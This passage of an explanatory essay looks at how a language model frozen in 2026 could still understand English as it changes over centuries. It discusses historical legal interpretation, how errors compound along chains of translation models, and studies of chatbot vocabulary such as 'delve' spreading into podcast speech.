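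This doesn't settle what "bear arms" meant, because it has two possible explanations. The phrase may have had a specifically military sense, or people may have written about arms mostly in connection with war. Automatic measures of semantic change also have difficulty separating a word's meaning from the topics people discuss. The rest of the clause was less clear. "Keep" occurred near "arms" in only 39 relevant passages, and about a fifth of those conflicted with a purely military reading. Phillips and Blackman concluded that the whole clause was a much closer call than either side of the Court had admitted.

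They also ask whose usage should count. The majority opinion in *Heller* referred to both "voters" and "ordinary citizens", but in the late eighteenth century women could vote only in New Jersey. Some of the Constitution's terms, such as "attainder of treason", were legal language that many citizens would not have understood. A frozen model's training text also comes from some groups more than others, so even a perfect copy of the model would not preserve everyone's usage.

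Experts can disagree about what an old phrase means even when they have plenty of evidence. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) gives citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the majority consulted nineteenth-century dictionaries, the debates in Congress, an 1812 ruling and English common law going back to 1608. It concluded that the phrase covers children whose parents are in the country unlawfully or temporarily. Three justices dissented, and a fourth agreed with the majority only in part. Brookings' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, rejects Trump order* notes that originalist scholars had used the same methods and reached opposite conclusions.

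These cases are the reverse of a frozen model's situation, because the readers are newer than the text. Judges can search an archive of the period they need, while a model frozen in 2026 has no text from 2326 unless people supply it. The method also works on text newer than the reader. A capable model frozen in 1975 could probably work out the new sense of "domestic violence" from a hundred examples from the 1990s.

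Stein's argument for precedent suggests that people in 2326 could also give the model a file of past decisions about which practices count as cruel, from which it would learn how they apply the word. Each document could state which year's usage governs it. The model's users would have to trust whoever chose the examples and decided the cases, and the American disputes show how much can depend on those choices.

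### Thirty translators or one

A translator could turn each request from 2326 into the English of 2026. Suppose engineers build a new translation program every ten years, and each program converts its own decade's English into that of the decade before. A request from 2326 would pass through 30 programs before it reached the model. If each one preserves the meaning of 99 percent of sentences, and nobody corrects the mistakes, then:

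share of sentences preserved = 0.99^30 = 0.74

About a quarter of the sentences would arrive with a changed meaning. If the model's answers went back through another 30 equally good programs, only 55 percent of exchanges would survive both journeys. The 99 percent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Preserved at each step | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
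|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 1% |

Preserving 95 percent of sentences over 300 years would require each program to get about 99.8 percent of them right. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. If all 30 programs failed on the same difficult sentences, 99 percent of sentences would still survive, but the lost ones might be those about consent or cruelty.

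Alternatively, engineers in 2326 could train one translator on archives from both periods and skip the chain, just as classicists read Cicero directly rather than through a series of medieval translations. This would work better than the chain if it preserved more than 74 percent of sentences. Today's best models can write passable imitations of nineteenth-century prose, but they exaggerate its old-fashioned features. A translator that similarly exaggerated the features of 2026 English might give the frozen model convincing text with the wrong meaning.

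The two arrangements require users to trust different people. Developers can test each link of the chain on speakers who have lived through both decades, although adults change how they use words and may not remember how they used one ten years earlier. By 2326, users would depend on the work of 30 teams, most of whose members would be dead. Each translation might have looked nearly perfect when it was made, so nobody would have noticed the losses adding up.

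With a direct translator, users have to trust one team and the archives. Nobody alive in 2326 will have grown up with the English of 2026, and someone who altered the old archive could change what "consent" seemed to have meant in 2026. Users could check a translation by comparing it with one from an independent team. They could also have the frozen model restate the translated request in other words, because its weights contain a separate record of how people used English in 2026.

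Both arrangements let the old model stay unchanged only as long as people keep building new ones. If nobody in 2326 can train a translator, or nobody trusts the people who can, the old model will again have to process the new language without help.

### Do models change how people speak?

Language models may also affect how quickly English changes, and in what direction. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words that it overused, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common in scientific abstracts. Many scientists may have had a model write or edit their abstracts, so researchers turned to unscripted speech to check whether people's own vocabulary had changed.

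*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared about 11 million words of science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with a similar amount from 2023 to 2025. Of 20 words associated with chatbots, 14 became more common and six less common. The overall increase was moderate but statistically significant, while 87 words with similar meanings showed no significant overall change. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "crucial" and "realm" declined. One long-running interview podcast made up about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones, so some of the change may reflect who was speaking. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the increase.

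*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. In a version that includes podcasts up to April 2026, they analysed 824,634 conversational episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they combined other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release, and used them to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, but it did not rise in sports podcasts.

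Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to about 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. By then the press and social media had made the word well known as a sign of machine-written text, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their estimates.

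An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that the words a chatbot uses directly influence the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 3 percent had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment does not show whether the effect lasts for days or years.

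So models can influence people's choice of words, at least for a while, but neither study shows that they slow language change. The use of "delve" rose and fell in less than four years, much faster than one word usually replaces another. A frozen model would still have interpreted it correctly, because only the word's frequency changed, not its meaning. Neither study tested whether chatbots give familiar words new senses, which would matter far more for a frozen model.

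In theory, a frozen model could slow change if enough people talked to it. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers in which one well-connected source never changes its preferred word. The source influenced many more speakers than an equally stubborn ordinary person did, including some who had no direct contact with it. A frozen model with a billion users might keep some usage close to its training text. But developers usually replace popular models within a few years, and a stored model that only one hospital consulted would have almost no effect on how everyone else spoke.
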